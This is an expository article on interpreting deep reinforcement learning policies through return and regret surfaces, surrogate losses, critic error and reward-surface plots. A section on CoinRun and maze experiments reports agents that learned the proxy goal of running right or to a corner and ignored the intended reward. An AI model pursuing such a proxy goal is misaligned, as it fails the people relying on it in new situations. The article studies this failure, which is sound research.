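# Interpreting deep reinforcement learning policies through the geometry of return and regret

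## What a deep reinforcement learning policy is and what one wants to know about it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose better actions by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its actions bring in more reward. Engineers can easily measure how well the trained agent scores, but they cannot tell from the parameters why it acts as it does or what it will do in a new situation. One approach treats the average score as a surface over all possible parameter settings and studies where that surface is flat, where it drops, and how far the parameters can move from a good solution before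 the score gets much worse. Researchers developed most of the tools for this on networks that learn from labelled examples, and the tools need some changes to work with rewards instead.

### A mouse, a grid and a piece of cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) train agents in a small grid environment, which we can use to define the basic terms. A mouse moves on an 11 by 11 grid of open cells surrounded by a wall, and one other cell holds cheese. The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The *observation* is the network's input. Here it is an array that marks each cell as wall, mouse, cheese or empty, so it contains the whole state (in a card game, it would contain only part of the state). The *actions*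 are up, down, left and right, and a move into the wall leaves the mouse where it was. The episode ends with a reward of 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, or with no reward when time runs out. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode's states, observations and actions in order.

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. A mouse that reaches the cheese on its Tth move therefore gets a return of γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, the return is 0.92 for five moves and 0.68 for twenty, the longest direct route on the grid. If the mouse reaches the cheese within the time limit, only the discount makes a shorter path better than a longer one.

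The *policy* is a network with parameters w that assigns probability π_w(a | o) to action a given observation o. Its expected return, R(w), is the return averaged over starting positions and the policy's own randomness. Its regret is the best attainable expected return minus R(w).

The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state onward under a given policy. Suppose the mouse stands directly below the cheese, away from the left-hand wall. Under the best policy, that state has value 1, since one move up ends the episode. Under a policy that moves up or left with equal probability, it has value 0.5, because half the time the mouse steps left and can never come back. A *critic* is a network that learns to estimate these values. It helps update the policy during training and is not used to choose actions afterwards.

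### From reward to a gradient

Let q_w(τ) be the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, and r(τ) the return of that trajectory. Then

R(w) = Σ q_w(τ) r(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

Since ∇q = q ∇log q, differentiating with respect to w gives

∇R(w) = E[ r(τ) ∇log q_w(τ) ], with τ drawn from q_w.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the chance of its starting state, the environment's responses, and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these contain w. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and every term about the environment drops out:

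∇log q_w(τ) = Σ ∇log π_w(a_t | o_t), summed over the steps t.

An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each term needs only the discounted rewards from step t onward. With r≥t for that sum,

∇R(w) = E[ Σ r≥t ∇log π_w(a_t | o_t) ].

This is the REINFORCE gradient. The agent plays a batch of episodes, averages the bracket over them and moves w a little in that direction, without ever knowing the rules of its environment. (A small print matters for anyone who studies the surface R(w) itself. The rule that Elliott and colleagues train with, like many implementations, starts the discount afresh at step t. That drops a factor γ^t from each term, so the update is close to the gradient of R(w) without being equal to it.)

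A classifier that learns from inputs x with labels y follows a gradient of nearly the same form:

E[ ∇log p_w(y | x) ], with (x, y) drawn from a fixed dataset.

One can read REINFORCE as this rule with the agent's own actions as the labels and the reward scaling the update towards each one. This comparison leaves out most of what makes reinforcement learning difficult.

The mouse is trained without labels for the correct move. The network samples each action a_t, and training weights that action by r≥t, the reward collected from step t onward. In the cheese grid, an episode that times out has weight zero at every step, so a mouse that never finds the cheese learns nothing under plain REINFORCE.

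The mouse's data also depend on the parameters. The classifier's average is over a fixed dataset, so checking a new w takes one more pass over the same examples. The mouse's average is over q_w, which changes with w, so checking a new w requires either new episodes or reweighting old ones by the ratio of their action probabilities under the new and old policies. A bad step can also prevent the agent from reaching the states it would need to visit to recover.

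Delayed reward also makes it hard to judge individual actions. If the mouse steps away from the cheese, turns round and walks to it, the step away gets a positive weight too, only a few per cent smaller than the weights of the steps around it. Averaging over many episodes eventually reveals that the detour was wasteful, but the gradient is noisy. A critic, which is a second network, reduces the noise by letting the weight measure how much better or worse things went than the critic's estimate for that state, but it introduces errors of its own. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm with a critic, also differentiates a surrogate loss instead of the return.

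### Behaviour, computation and history

An engineer with a trained agent may want to know what it does, which she can learn by running it and watching. She may also want to know what its network computes to produce that behavior, for example whether the mouse's network encodes the position of the cheese. Answering that requires access to the network's internals. Finally, she may want to know which policies the agent passed through in training and why it ended with this one rather than another with the same score.

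The way a network represents a policy can change while its behaviour stays the same. Elliott and colleagues, for instance, report networks whose estimated complexity kept falling after their behaviour had settled. They attribute this to training finding simpler representations of the same policy, which requires that different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

Many different settings of the network's weights w can produce the same policy. *Parameter space* is the set of all settings of w, and *policy space* is the set of all tables of action probabilities. For the mouse, a table contains four probabilities that sum to one in each of 14,520 states, so it has 43,560 free numbers whatever the size of the network. The network's map from parameter space to policy space is many-to-one. For example, exchanging two hidden units together with all their connections leaves every output the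 same. With the common ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. Some of these equivalent settings lie far apart, and others form continuous families along which the return is constant.

In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of parameter space is redundant in this way. They generated tens of thousands of random policy networks, kept those whose actions were most unusual, and trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and rebuilds it) to reproduce the policies' actions rather than their weights. On Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, they compressed the largest networks from 121,801 parameters to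 a single number. Policies rebuilt from that number matched the originals on the standard task. Depending on the size of the collection, they recovered 68 to 79 per cent of the originals' performance when the task was to keep up speed, and 39 to 78 per cent when it was to stay high on the slope. The researchers conjecture that the number of dimensions of behaviour depends more on the environment than on the network. Because they used random networks on an easy problem, their result is better evidence about redundancy across parameter space as a whole than about redundancy near a well-trained agent.

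Distance in policy space is also a poor guide to performance. A mouse that goes up and then left and one that goes left and then up differ in thousands of entries of the table but score the same. Yet changing one entry in a perfect deterministic policy can make a cell on the way to the cheese send the mouse back to the cell it came from. The mouse then moves back and forth between the two cells until time runs out, so every route through that cell earns nothing. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, make this point against the earlier method of matching actions. The known bound on how far two policies' state visits can diverge is the largest divergence between their action probabilities in any state, multiplied by the length of the episode, so it guarantees very little over long episodes.

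### CoinRun: two goals with one score

Watching the agent is not always sufficient, even for practical purposes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, using CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels of the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10, which is the only reward. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. Agents trained with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps became good at them. When the coin lay in random reachable places instead, the agents still dodged the enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

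In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this situation generally: a level fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true one if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If a share α of the training levels does distinguish them, and returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses at most α in expected return. Any training process that stops within α of the optimum may therefore produce that policy. In CoinRun α was zero, so further training on the same levels could not have ruled out a policy that simply goes right.

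Replications agree on the main finding but differ a little on how completely the agents ignore the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used another training algorithm and a recurrent network, averaged over ten seeds, and found nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. In *CoinRun*, a paper that promotes their company's proprietary remedy, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report that the ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 random-coin levels, against 55.50 per cent for a script that only moves right. They attribute the gap to the trained agent being better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues' agents also did slightly better than a baseline that treats the coin as invisible, but Armstrong and colleagues scored their agents differently, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. Without a baseline, a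 success rate near 60 per cent could easily be mistaken for evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

How much training must vary to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy differs between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in a mouse trained in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. The mouse kept relying on location even when the cheese's position in training varied over a region around the corner, until that region was quite large. The bound in α limits which policies training may settle on, but does not determine which one it will.

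"Go right" is one of several guesses about what the agents learned. They might have learned to go to the wall, which looks the same in an ordinary level. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through it. The critic's value estimates, however, peaked just before the wall, and in a comparison over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the policy and the critic had learned different proxies, even though they were outputs of one shared network from one training run.

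Each of these tests distinguished only between hypotheses that someone had thought to compare. The tests also don't show what is inside the network. Shah and colleagues state that their definition of a goal describes only behaviour and does not require the network to represent the goal. In their account of the cause, two settings of the parameters w do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random initial weights. The return surface over the training levels has the same height at both settings, but its shape around them may differ.

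### What interpreters of these agents have mostly done

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. The dominant approach to explaining a whole policy is to use a readable model in place of the network. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy from the outset, including 12 that use rules and 10 that use decision trees, and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to a trained network, half of them with trees. Another large family of methods looks for the input features that matter to a decision. It includes saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels.

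A distilled tree can be very useful, but it describes a single policy. A perfect tree would be the same for every parameter setting that yields that policy, and a tree fitted only to CoinRun's training levels could split on the coin or on the wall with equal accuracy. Saulières's three targets do not include the training process. Work on the geometry of the return surface is newer and much scarcer. Elliott and colleagues describe complexity bias in reinforcement learning as little explored, and the studies they cite on reward-surface shape and flatness in this field date from 2022 or later.

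## Choosing the function to study: return, regret, value error or surrogate loss

Studying the surface around a trained network requires a function that assigns a number to each setting of its parameters. For a classifier, the average training loss is an easy choice because training lowers it and it is also a fair measure of how good the network is. For a policy, the quantity that training lowers is not the same as the measure of quality. An agent trained with PPO has an expected return, a regret, a surrogate loss that the algorithm differentiates, and a critic with its own error. One can plot all four, but the same change to the network can improve some and worsen others.

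| Function | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | R(w) = E[r(τ)], with τ drawn from q_w | How well does this policy score? |
| Regret | G(w) = R_max − R(w) | How far is it from the best attainable score? |
| PPO surrogate | L(w; w_old), a reweighted average of advantages over a batch played by w_old | Which small change to the policy looks promising, given the latest batch? |
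| Critic's error | E[(V_u(s) − V_w(s))²], over the states that policy w visits | How accurate are the critic's estimates for this policy? |

Here V_w is the true value function of the policy with parameters w, and V_u is the estimate of a critic with parameters u. An action's *advantage* in a state is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state.

Return and regret depend only on the policy parameters, w. The regret surface is the return surface turned upside down, so the two have the same flat regions and, apart from the sign, the same slopes and curvature. The critic's error varies with the critic's parameters, u, while the policy stays fixed. The surrogate loss also depends on a second set of policy parameters, w_old, which changes throughout training.

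### Values over states, returns over parameters

The value function assigns a value to each state under one fixed policy. For the best mouse policy, these values form a hill around the cheese. The return surface assigns one number to each setting w of the network's weights. That number is the policy's average value over starting states, R(w) = E[V_w(s₀)], where s₀ is drawn from the start distribution.

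The term "value landscape" can be confusing because *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the surface over parameters, rather than a map of value over states. The paper shows that this surface can be non-concave (a straight line between two of its points can pass above it) even in a problem with a single state, where there is no map over states. A value map that shows a neat hill over the maze is therefore no evidence that training had an easy surface to climb.

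*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2026) treats reward maximisation as optimisation over the long-term behaviour achievable in an environment, rather than over the policy's weights. Many weight settings give the same behaviour, so a result about the shape of the return over behaviours does not carry over directly to the weights.

### Why the surrogate is a poor map of performance

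PPO works in cycles. It plays a batch of episodes with the current parameters, which become w_old, and estimates the advantage Â of every action taken. Then it makes several passes over the batch, changing w by gradient steps on

L(w; w_old) = average of min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ), where ρ = π_w(a | s) / π_w_old(a | s).

The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's, so it starts at 1. Clipping ρ to a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, removes the incentive to push the probability further in the favoured direction once ρ leaves that band. After these passes, PPO discards the batch and collects another, which gives it a new function to maximise.

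Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, derive this procedure as an approximation to the gradient of the return. Exact reweighting of old data would multiply the probability ratios of every action up to the current step, and this product can vary enormously when the two policies differ. PPO keeps only the current action's ratio and uses the old policy's advantages. For bounded rewards and smoothly varying policies, they prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most a constant times the distance between w and w_old. If the advantages are accurate, the surrogate therefore has the correct gradient at w_old, but its gradient can be less accurate further away.

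The surrogate's height doesn't measure how well a policy performs, even at w_old. A policy's advantages average to zero in every state by definition, so the surrogate is zero at the start of each cycle for weak and strong policies alike. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) similarly argues that the PPO-style objective of GRPO, a relative of PPO that developers use on language models, is zero everywhere if it is read as an average over on-policy data.

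A two-step problem from Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, is small enough to show how the surrogate can point the wrong way. In the first state the agent moves on to the second with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode. In the second it earns 1 with probability p₂ and otherwise nothing. Without discounting, the return is p₁p₂. Suppose the old policy has p₁ = p₂ = 0.5. With exact advantages, summed over the steps of an episode, the surrogate works out as

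0.5(p₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(p₂ − 0.5),

as long as every ratio stays inside the clipping band. The true change in return is this plus (p₁ − 0.5)(p₂ − 0.5). Now let an update raise p₁ to 0.6 and lower p₂ to 0.41. All the ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2 and the surrogate rises by 0.005, yet the return falls from 0.25 to 0.246. The new policy reaches the second state more often and does worse there, while the old batch still contains visits to that state at the old rate. (In a problem with a single decision there are no later states, and the unclipped surrogate equals the change in return exactly.) *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) describes the general bargain: PPO and GRPO get less noisy updates out of a frozen batch, and in exchange they optimise something other than the return.

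### Surrogate and true reward, measured

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined how much the surrogate and true reward surfaces differ in practice. They trained small policy networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on three simulated locomotion tasks (Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper). They used PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that maximizes a similar surrogate under an explicit limit on how far the policy may move. At several stages of training, they evaluated the surrogate and the true reward at nearby parameter settings, along the direction of the algorithm's step and along a random direction. They estimated the true reward at each point from a million state-action pairs. For the update itself, they compared the roughly 2,000 pairs these algorithms normally use with a sample several orders of magnitude larger.

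The surrogate and true reward surfaces roughly agreed early in training. Later, with ordinary sample sizes, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. A larger sample mostly fixed this for TRPO, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the true reward, so sampling noise cannot fully explain the mismatch.

The PPO runs clipped and normalised the rewards and the TRPO runs did neither, so part of PPO's misalignment may come from building the surrogate on altered rewards rather than from the algorithm itself. The networks are also small, and a slice through two directions leaves out nearly all the others. The plots do not explain why the agents kept improving throughout. Still, the result shows that a surrogate plot cannot be read as a plot of performance.

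The true surface has its own drawback, which is that measuring it accurately takes many trajectories. When Ilyas and colleagues estimated it from as few trajectories as an ordinary update uses, it looked so jagged that they couldn't tell good parameters from bad ones. With many more trajectories, it turned out to be fairly smooth.

Training with plain REINFORCE, which has no surrogate, does not always avoid this problem. Nota and Thomas prove that the update in the common version, which omits the factor γ^t, need not be the gradient of any function. In the two-step problem, let p₁ = σ(θ₁) and p₂ = σ(θ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the update were the gradient of a function, the rate at which its θ₂-component changes with θ₁ would equal the rate at which its θ₁-component changes with θ₂. For this REINFORCE update, the rates differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is never zero for γ below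 1.

With γ = 0.98 that discrepancy is small, but the consequences are not always small. In another of their examples, a single parameter controls the action in every state and γ is 0. The exact expected update then drives the agent towards the worst possible policy by both discounted and undiscounted return. They add that similar cases exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough. All eight algorithms they reviewed in a popular software library leave out the factor, though the proof does not cover all of those algorithms' full updates. For instance, a surrogate with its batch held fixed does have a gradient. In general, the function an algorithm climbs may be temporary or may not exist, whereas R(w) can be studied regardless of which algorithm produced w.

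### The critic's error

Computing the critic's error directly requires the true values V_w, which means playing many episodes from each state. Training therefore uses a substitute target built partly from the critic's own earlier estimates. Ilyas and colleagues found that on Walker2d the critic predicted its training targets well, even for states held out of its training data, but was off by about 50 per cent against the actual returns. A low critic loss therefore does not show that the critic's value estimates are accurate.

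Another common substitute is the *Bellman error*, the gap between the estimate for a state and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that the size of this gap is only loosely related to that of the value error, and that a function with a lower Bellman error everywhere need not have a lower value error anywhere. In the mouse example, if γ is 0.98 and every estimate is too high by 0.5, the errors in neighbouring cells nearly cancel, and the Bellman error away from the cheese is only 0.01.

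An inaccurate critic can still be very useful as a baseline. The agents that Ilyas and colleagues trained without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward. The critic's error is the right function to study when asking why updates are noisy or biased, or what the critic has learned. It doesn't measure how good the policy is, since a critic can predict a terrible policy's returns perfectly.

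### What regret adds to return

Regret is the optimal return minus the policy's return. It is useful because a regret of zero always means the policy is optimal, whereas the optimal return depends on where the agent starts. For example, with γ = 0.98, a return of 0.68 is optimal for a mouse that starts twenty moves from the cheese but poor for one that starts next to it.

Regret also has a useful form for single episodes. Elliott and colleagues write it as the average of

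g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ),

where V*(s₀) is the best expected return from the state in which the episode began. Suppose the mouse starts five moves from the cheese half the time and twenty moves away the other half. The best returns are 0.92 and 0.68, so R_max is 0.80. If one subtracted each return from 0.80, a perfect mouse would get −0.12 for the short episodes and +0.12 for the long ones, as though it had done better than perfectly in some and badly in others. With the baseline matched to the start, every perfect episode gets zero. Both versions have the same average, because the policy has no influence on where it starts. But Elliott and colleagues extend a theory of supervised losses to regret, and their proof needs g(τ) never to be negative. A constant baseline would break that condition as soon as starts vary.

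The average of g(τ) is G(w) + c, where the constant c is zero if the network can match the best return from every start. The network may be unable to do so. For example, suppose a mouse faces two doors, with cheese equally likely to be behind either, and can't see which door hides it. For each starting state, some policy always gets the cheese, so V* is 1 in both. But no single policy succeeds more than half the time across the two, so c is 0.5. Elliott and colleagues assume that c is zero.

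The regret from a given fault depends on the discount factor. If a mouse starts five moves from the cheese and wastes two moves on the way, its regret is 0.125 with γ = 0.9, 0.037 with γ = 0.98, 0.019 with γ = 0.99 and zero with γ = 1.

Discounting can even invert the regret surface. In an example by Nota and Thomas, the agent receives a reward of 1 immediately with probability p, and otherwise a reward of 2 two steps later. The regret is (1 − p)/2 with γ = 0.5 and p without discounting, so parameters that are nearly optimal in one case are nearly the worst possible in the other.

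The start distribution matters in the same way. In the cheese grid, Elliott and colleagues put the cheese in the top-left corner in a share 1 − α of episodes and anywhere at random in the rest. Since one policy can be optimal from every start, the regret is a simple mixture:

G_α(w) = (1 − α) G_corner(w) + α G_uniform(w).

A mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese has G_corner = 0, so its regret is α times what it loses under uniform placement. At α = 0 it is as good as a mouse that seeks the cheese, which is the CoinRun problem again. Elliott and colleagues observe that changing α and γ strictly between 0 and 1 leaves the set of optimal parameters the same and changes only the height and steepness of regret elsewhere. That lets them compare agents from different training conditions on one fixed regret function. Because the height changes, a regret value is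 hard to interpret without its γ and start distribution.

Computing regret requires knowing R_max. Elliott and colleagues can compute R_max exactly in the cheese grid because it has so few states, but nobody can do so for Humanoid or CoinRun. Without R_max, one can still measure slopes, curvature and differences between two policies, because R_max is only a constant, but one can't tell where regret is zero. Substituting the best observed return for R_max underestimates regret, perhaps by a lot, since Ilyas and colleagues remark that their agents came nowhere near the maximum reward possible on their tasks. Per-episode regret is even harder to compute because it requires the best return from each starting state.

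### A two-armed bandit

A *bandit* is a problem with a single decision, named after slot machines. Let one arm pay 1 and the other 0, and let the policy choose the paying arm with probability p = σ(θ). The return is p, so the regret is

G(θ) = 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^θ), with slope −p(1 − p).

A supervised learner with the same single parameter, trained on the label "paying arm", would instead minimise the cross-entropy

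−log p = log(1 + e^(−θ)), with slope −(1 − p).

| θ | Regret | Slope of regret | Cross-entropy | Slope of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 | 10.00 | −0.99995 |
| −5 | 0.993 | −0.0066 | 5.007 | −0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0066 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 |

Cross-entropy equals −log(1 − G), where G is the regret, so the two functions rank all policies identically and almost coincide near the optimum. They differ where the policy is bad. The slope of the regret is the slope of the cross-entropy multiplied by p, the probability of the right choice, which makes it about 150 times smaller at θ = −5. This is because the classifier sees the right answer every time, whereas the bandit agent has to find it by chance. If θ moves at a speed equal to the slope, getting from −5 to 0 takes 6 units of time on the cross-entropy and 158 on the regret.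 Starting from −10, it takes 11 and about 22,000.

Regret is bounded, so it flattens where the policy is bad. The bandit's regret, for example, levels off as it approaches its upper limit of 1. Its slope is exactly the same at θ = −5 and θ = 5, so a small gradient does not distinguish a nearly perfect policy from a nearly hopeless one. The value of the regret does, because the minimum is known to be zero. The flatness also causes trouble for methods that explore around a solution by random steps. Elliott and colleagues note that regret provides little information to a sampler that has drifted among bad policies, whereas cross-entropy is unbounded and still varies informatively there.

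Adding more arms does not remove the flatness. Mei and colleagues give an example with three arms whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4, where the policy chooses the best arm with a tiny probability 2ε. The regret is close to 1, but the norm of the gradient is at most 3ε. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), agents trained on three-armed bandits from a policy that already heavily favored a bad arm learned nothing with either the usual sampled gradient or the exact expected gradient. The exact gradient has no sampling noise, so the failure must come from the shape of the surface.

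A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. In *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024), this bonus helped agents on ten-armed bandits escape an initial policy that favoured the worst arm. With a bonus of fixed size, though, the agent could not converge to the optimal policy. The bonus changes the function and moves its optimum, so anyone studying an agent trained this way has to decide whether to include the bonus in the function they analyse.

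The bandit's regret also has no minimum, because it is positive at every finite θ and approaches zero only as θ goes to infinity. Mei and colleagues prove that under gradient ascent on softmax bandits, regret falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps and no faster, so θ keeps increasing for as long as training lasts. Cross-entropy with perfect labels has no minimum either, but a little label noise gives it one. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the minimum is at p = 0.9, where θ is about 2.2. Noise in the rewards does not give regret a minimum. If the arms' mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the return is 0.1 + 0.8p, and the best policy is still to choose the better arm every time.

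This matters because the geometric tools describe the neighbourhood of a minimum, and here there is none. Elliott and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by requiring the parameters to lie in a closed and bounded region, on which any continuous function attains its minimum. In the bandit, if θ can be at most B, the minimum is at the boundary θ = B, where the slope is still nonzero. The best available policy chooses the wrong arm with probability 1/(1 + e^B), so the constant c, which they assume is zero, is slightly positive. The same is true of any softmax network with bounded weights whose task requires giving some action zero probability, as the cheese grid does. When the region is large, c is tiny, but the assumption still holds only approximately.

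## Plotting reward surfaces and measuring their curvature

Even a small policy network has thousands of parameters, too many to plot its return against all of them. Researchers can instead plot a slice, which shows how the return changes as the parameters move away from their trained values in one or two directions. They can also measure how sharply the return curves around those values. Both methods come from work on image classifiers, where flat regions often go with good performance on new data. Researchers hope that policies in flat regions will similarly keep their behaviour under small disturbances.

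### Drawing the surface

Li and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in 2018 to plot the training losses of image classifiers. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, adapted it to the expected return of a policy. It goes as follows:

1. Pick a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters w saved during training.
2. Draw two directions, d and e, by sampling one Gaussian number for every parameter.
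3. Rescale each direction filter by filter. A filter is the set of weights that feed one hidden unit, or one channel in an image network. If w_j is a filter and d_j is the matching part of d, replace d_j with d_j × ‖w_j‖ / ‖d_j‖.
4. For each point (a, b) on a grid, commonly 31 by 31, load the parameters w + ad + be, play many episodes and plot the average return.
5. Repeat along the policy gradient, either alone or with one random direction as the second axis.

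The choice of checkpoint determines which part of the reward surface a plot shows. Sullivan and colleagues used the best checkpoint from each training run, usually from the last tenth of training, so their main plots show where good agents ended up and omit the regions they passed through earlier in training.

Because of the rescaling in step 3, moving a distance of 1 along d changes each filter by an amount equal to its own length. A grid from −1 to 1 therefore includes networks whose random part is as large as their trained part. Neighbouring points on a 31 by 31 grid with this range differ by about 7 per cent of each filter's length, which is too coarse to show the effect of one small training update. Sullivan and colleagues used this range for most tasks and −3 to 3 for others, choosing the ranges by hand to bring out interesting features. Two of their plots can therefore look equally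 steep even though one covers three times the distance.

The return also needs a discount factor, γ. Sullivan and colleagues set γ to 1, which in the cheese grid would give direct and wasteful routes the same return and so put them on one plateau.

Even for a fixed task, the reward surface depends on what the parameters control. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares optimising a policy network with optimising a list of joint torques for each moment of the episode, using the same simulated bodies. The surfaces for policy networks had almost round peaks, while those for torque lists became noisier or gained more separate peaks as episodes grew longer.

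Step 5 matters because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In a network with 10,000 parameters, the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.01, so a random slice shows almost nothing about the direction training is about to take. Sullivan and colleagues estimated the gradient from a million environment steps, scaled it to length 1 and measured the return at distances up to 0.4 along it. This scaling is unrelated to the filter rescaling, so the steepness along the two axes is not directly comparable.

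### Plateaus and cliffs

Sullivan and colleagues plotted reward surfaces for 27 environments: five classic toy control problems, ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and twelve Atari games. They trained all the agents with PPO. For four of the environments, they repeated the training and plotting with 18 random seeds, and each environment's surfaces looked very similar across seeds.

The toy problems had broad peaks that often filled the plot, even over the wider range. Some, such as CartPole, had a plateau at the maximum score. CartPole's score is capped at 500, so every policy that balances the pole for the whole episode gets the same score. Atari games with frequent rewards had large, smooth peaks, while those with rare rewards had surfaces that were mostly flat, or flat with noisy spikes. Peak size roughly matched how hard researchers consider each task, but this is a judgement by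 eye against informal categories, and the paper proposes no metric for predicting the difficulty of a new task.

Along the gradient, the return sometimes rose briefly and then collapsed. Sullivan and colleagues called these drops cliffs and found them occasionally in almost every environment. Any slope looks like a cliff if the axis covers enough distance, so they needed evidence that did not depend on the scale. In a task that involved balancing a double pendulum, the return fell much faster along the gradient than in the opposite direction at the same scale.

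They also tested whether cliffs predict what happens in training. They selected 12 checkpoints at which the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of the plotted distance, and by at least a quarter of the plot's full range of returns. They compared these with 12 other checkpoints. They trained from each checkpoint ten times, for 2,048 more steps each time, and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after. They did this with both PPO and A2C, an older algorithm that has a critic but lacks PPO's clipping.

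The cliffs in the plots predict where A2C performs worse. Across eight combinations of learning rate and batch length, A2C lost between 0.3 and 8.5 per cent of its return at the cliff checkpoints. At the other checkpoints, it gained up to 4.4 per cent in seven of the eight combinations.

The paper also concludes that PPO avoids cliffs, but this is less certain. PPO's return changed by no more than 0.4 per cent in any combination, at cliffs or elsewhere, which would also happen if its updates barely changed the policy in 2,048 steps. Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and they deliberately included badly tuned settings, so the experiment does not show how often cliffs hurt ordinary training.

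Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe a case in which the plots explain very little. They trained PPO agents whose actions were joint torques, target velocities or target positions, and plotted both the return and PPO's surrogate loss with 200,000 samples per point. On Reacher, a simulated arm task, the torque agent learned poorly and its loss surface was rugged, which fits the usual view that rugged surfaces make learning harder. On a walking task, the torque agent learned much better than the comparison agent, yet their surfaces looked alike.

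The accuracy of the gradient estimates did not explain why some agents learned better. On Reacher, the agents that learned better had less accurate estimates. A plot also shows the surface at only one point in training, while the agent's data change throughout, and agents at different skill levels visit different states. A rugged surface may therefore explain slow learning, but an agent may still learn slowly on a smooth one.

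### How many episodes a point needs

Each height on the plot is an average over random episodes. Suppose the return has a standard deviation of 0.4, as it does for a mouse that earns 1 in four episodes out of five and nothing in the fifth. With n episodes at each of two points, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.4 × √(2/n). For a true difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

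n = 2 × (2 × 0.4 / 0.01)² = 12,800.

A 31 by 31 grid has 961 points, so the whole plot takes about 12.3 million episodes.

Many plots use far fewer episodes per point. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) averaged ten. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of ten has a standard error of 0.13. The highest and lowest of 961 such averages would typically differ by about 0.8 even if the true surface were flat. Small bumps in a plot like that mean little unless the returns vary much less from episode to episode.

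Sullivan and colleagues estimated the return at each point from at least 200,000 environment steps and published the standard errors. These averaged 0.8 per cent of the mean return for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but 22 per cent for the Atari game Breakout and 65 per cent for Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. They report that the surface for Montezuma's Revenge has nearby peaks that the agent failed to find in training. Those peaks may be noise, because with errors of that size, the highest of 961 points on a flat surface could easily look three times as high as the average. Replaying the highest points with fresh episodes would test this.

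Using the same starting states and random numbers at both points can reduce the noise with less computation than playing more episodes, provided the returns at the two points rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, the number of episodes needed drops from 12,800 to 1,280. In a world as small as the cheese grid, sampling is unnecessary because working backwards from the time limit gives the exact value of every state under any policy.

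### Roughness that more episodes do not remove

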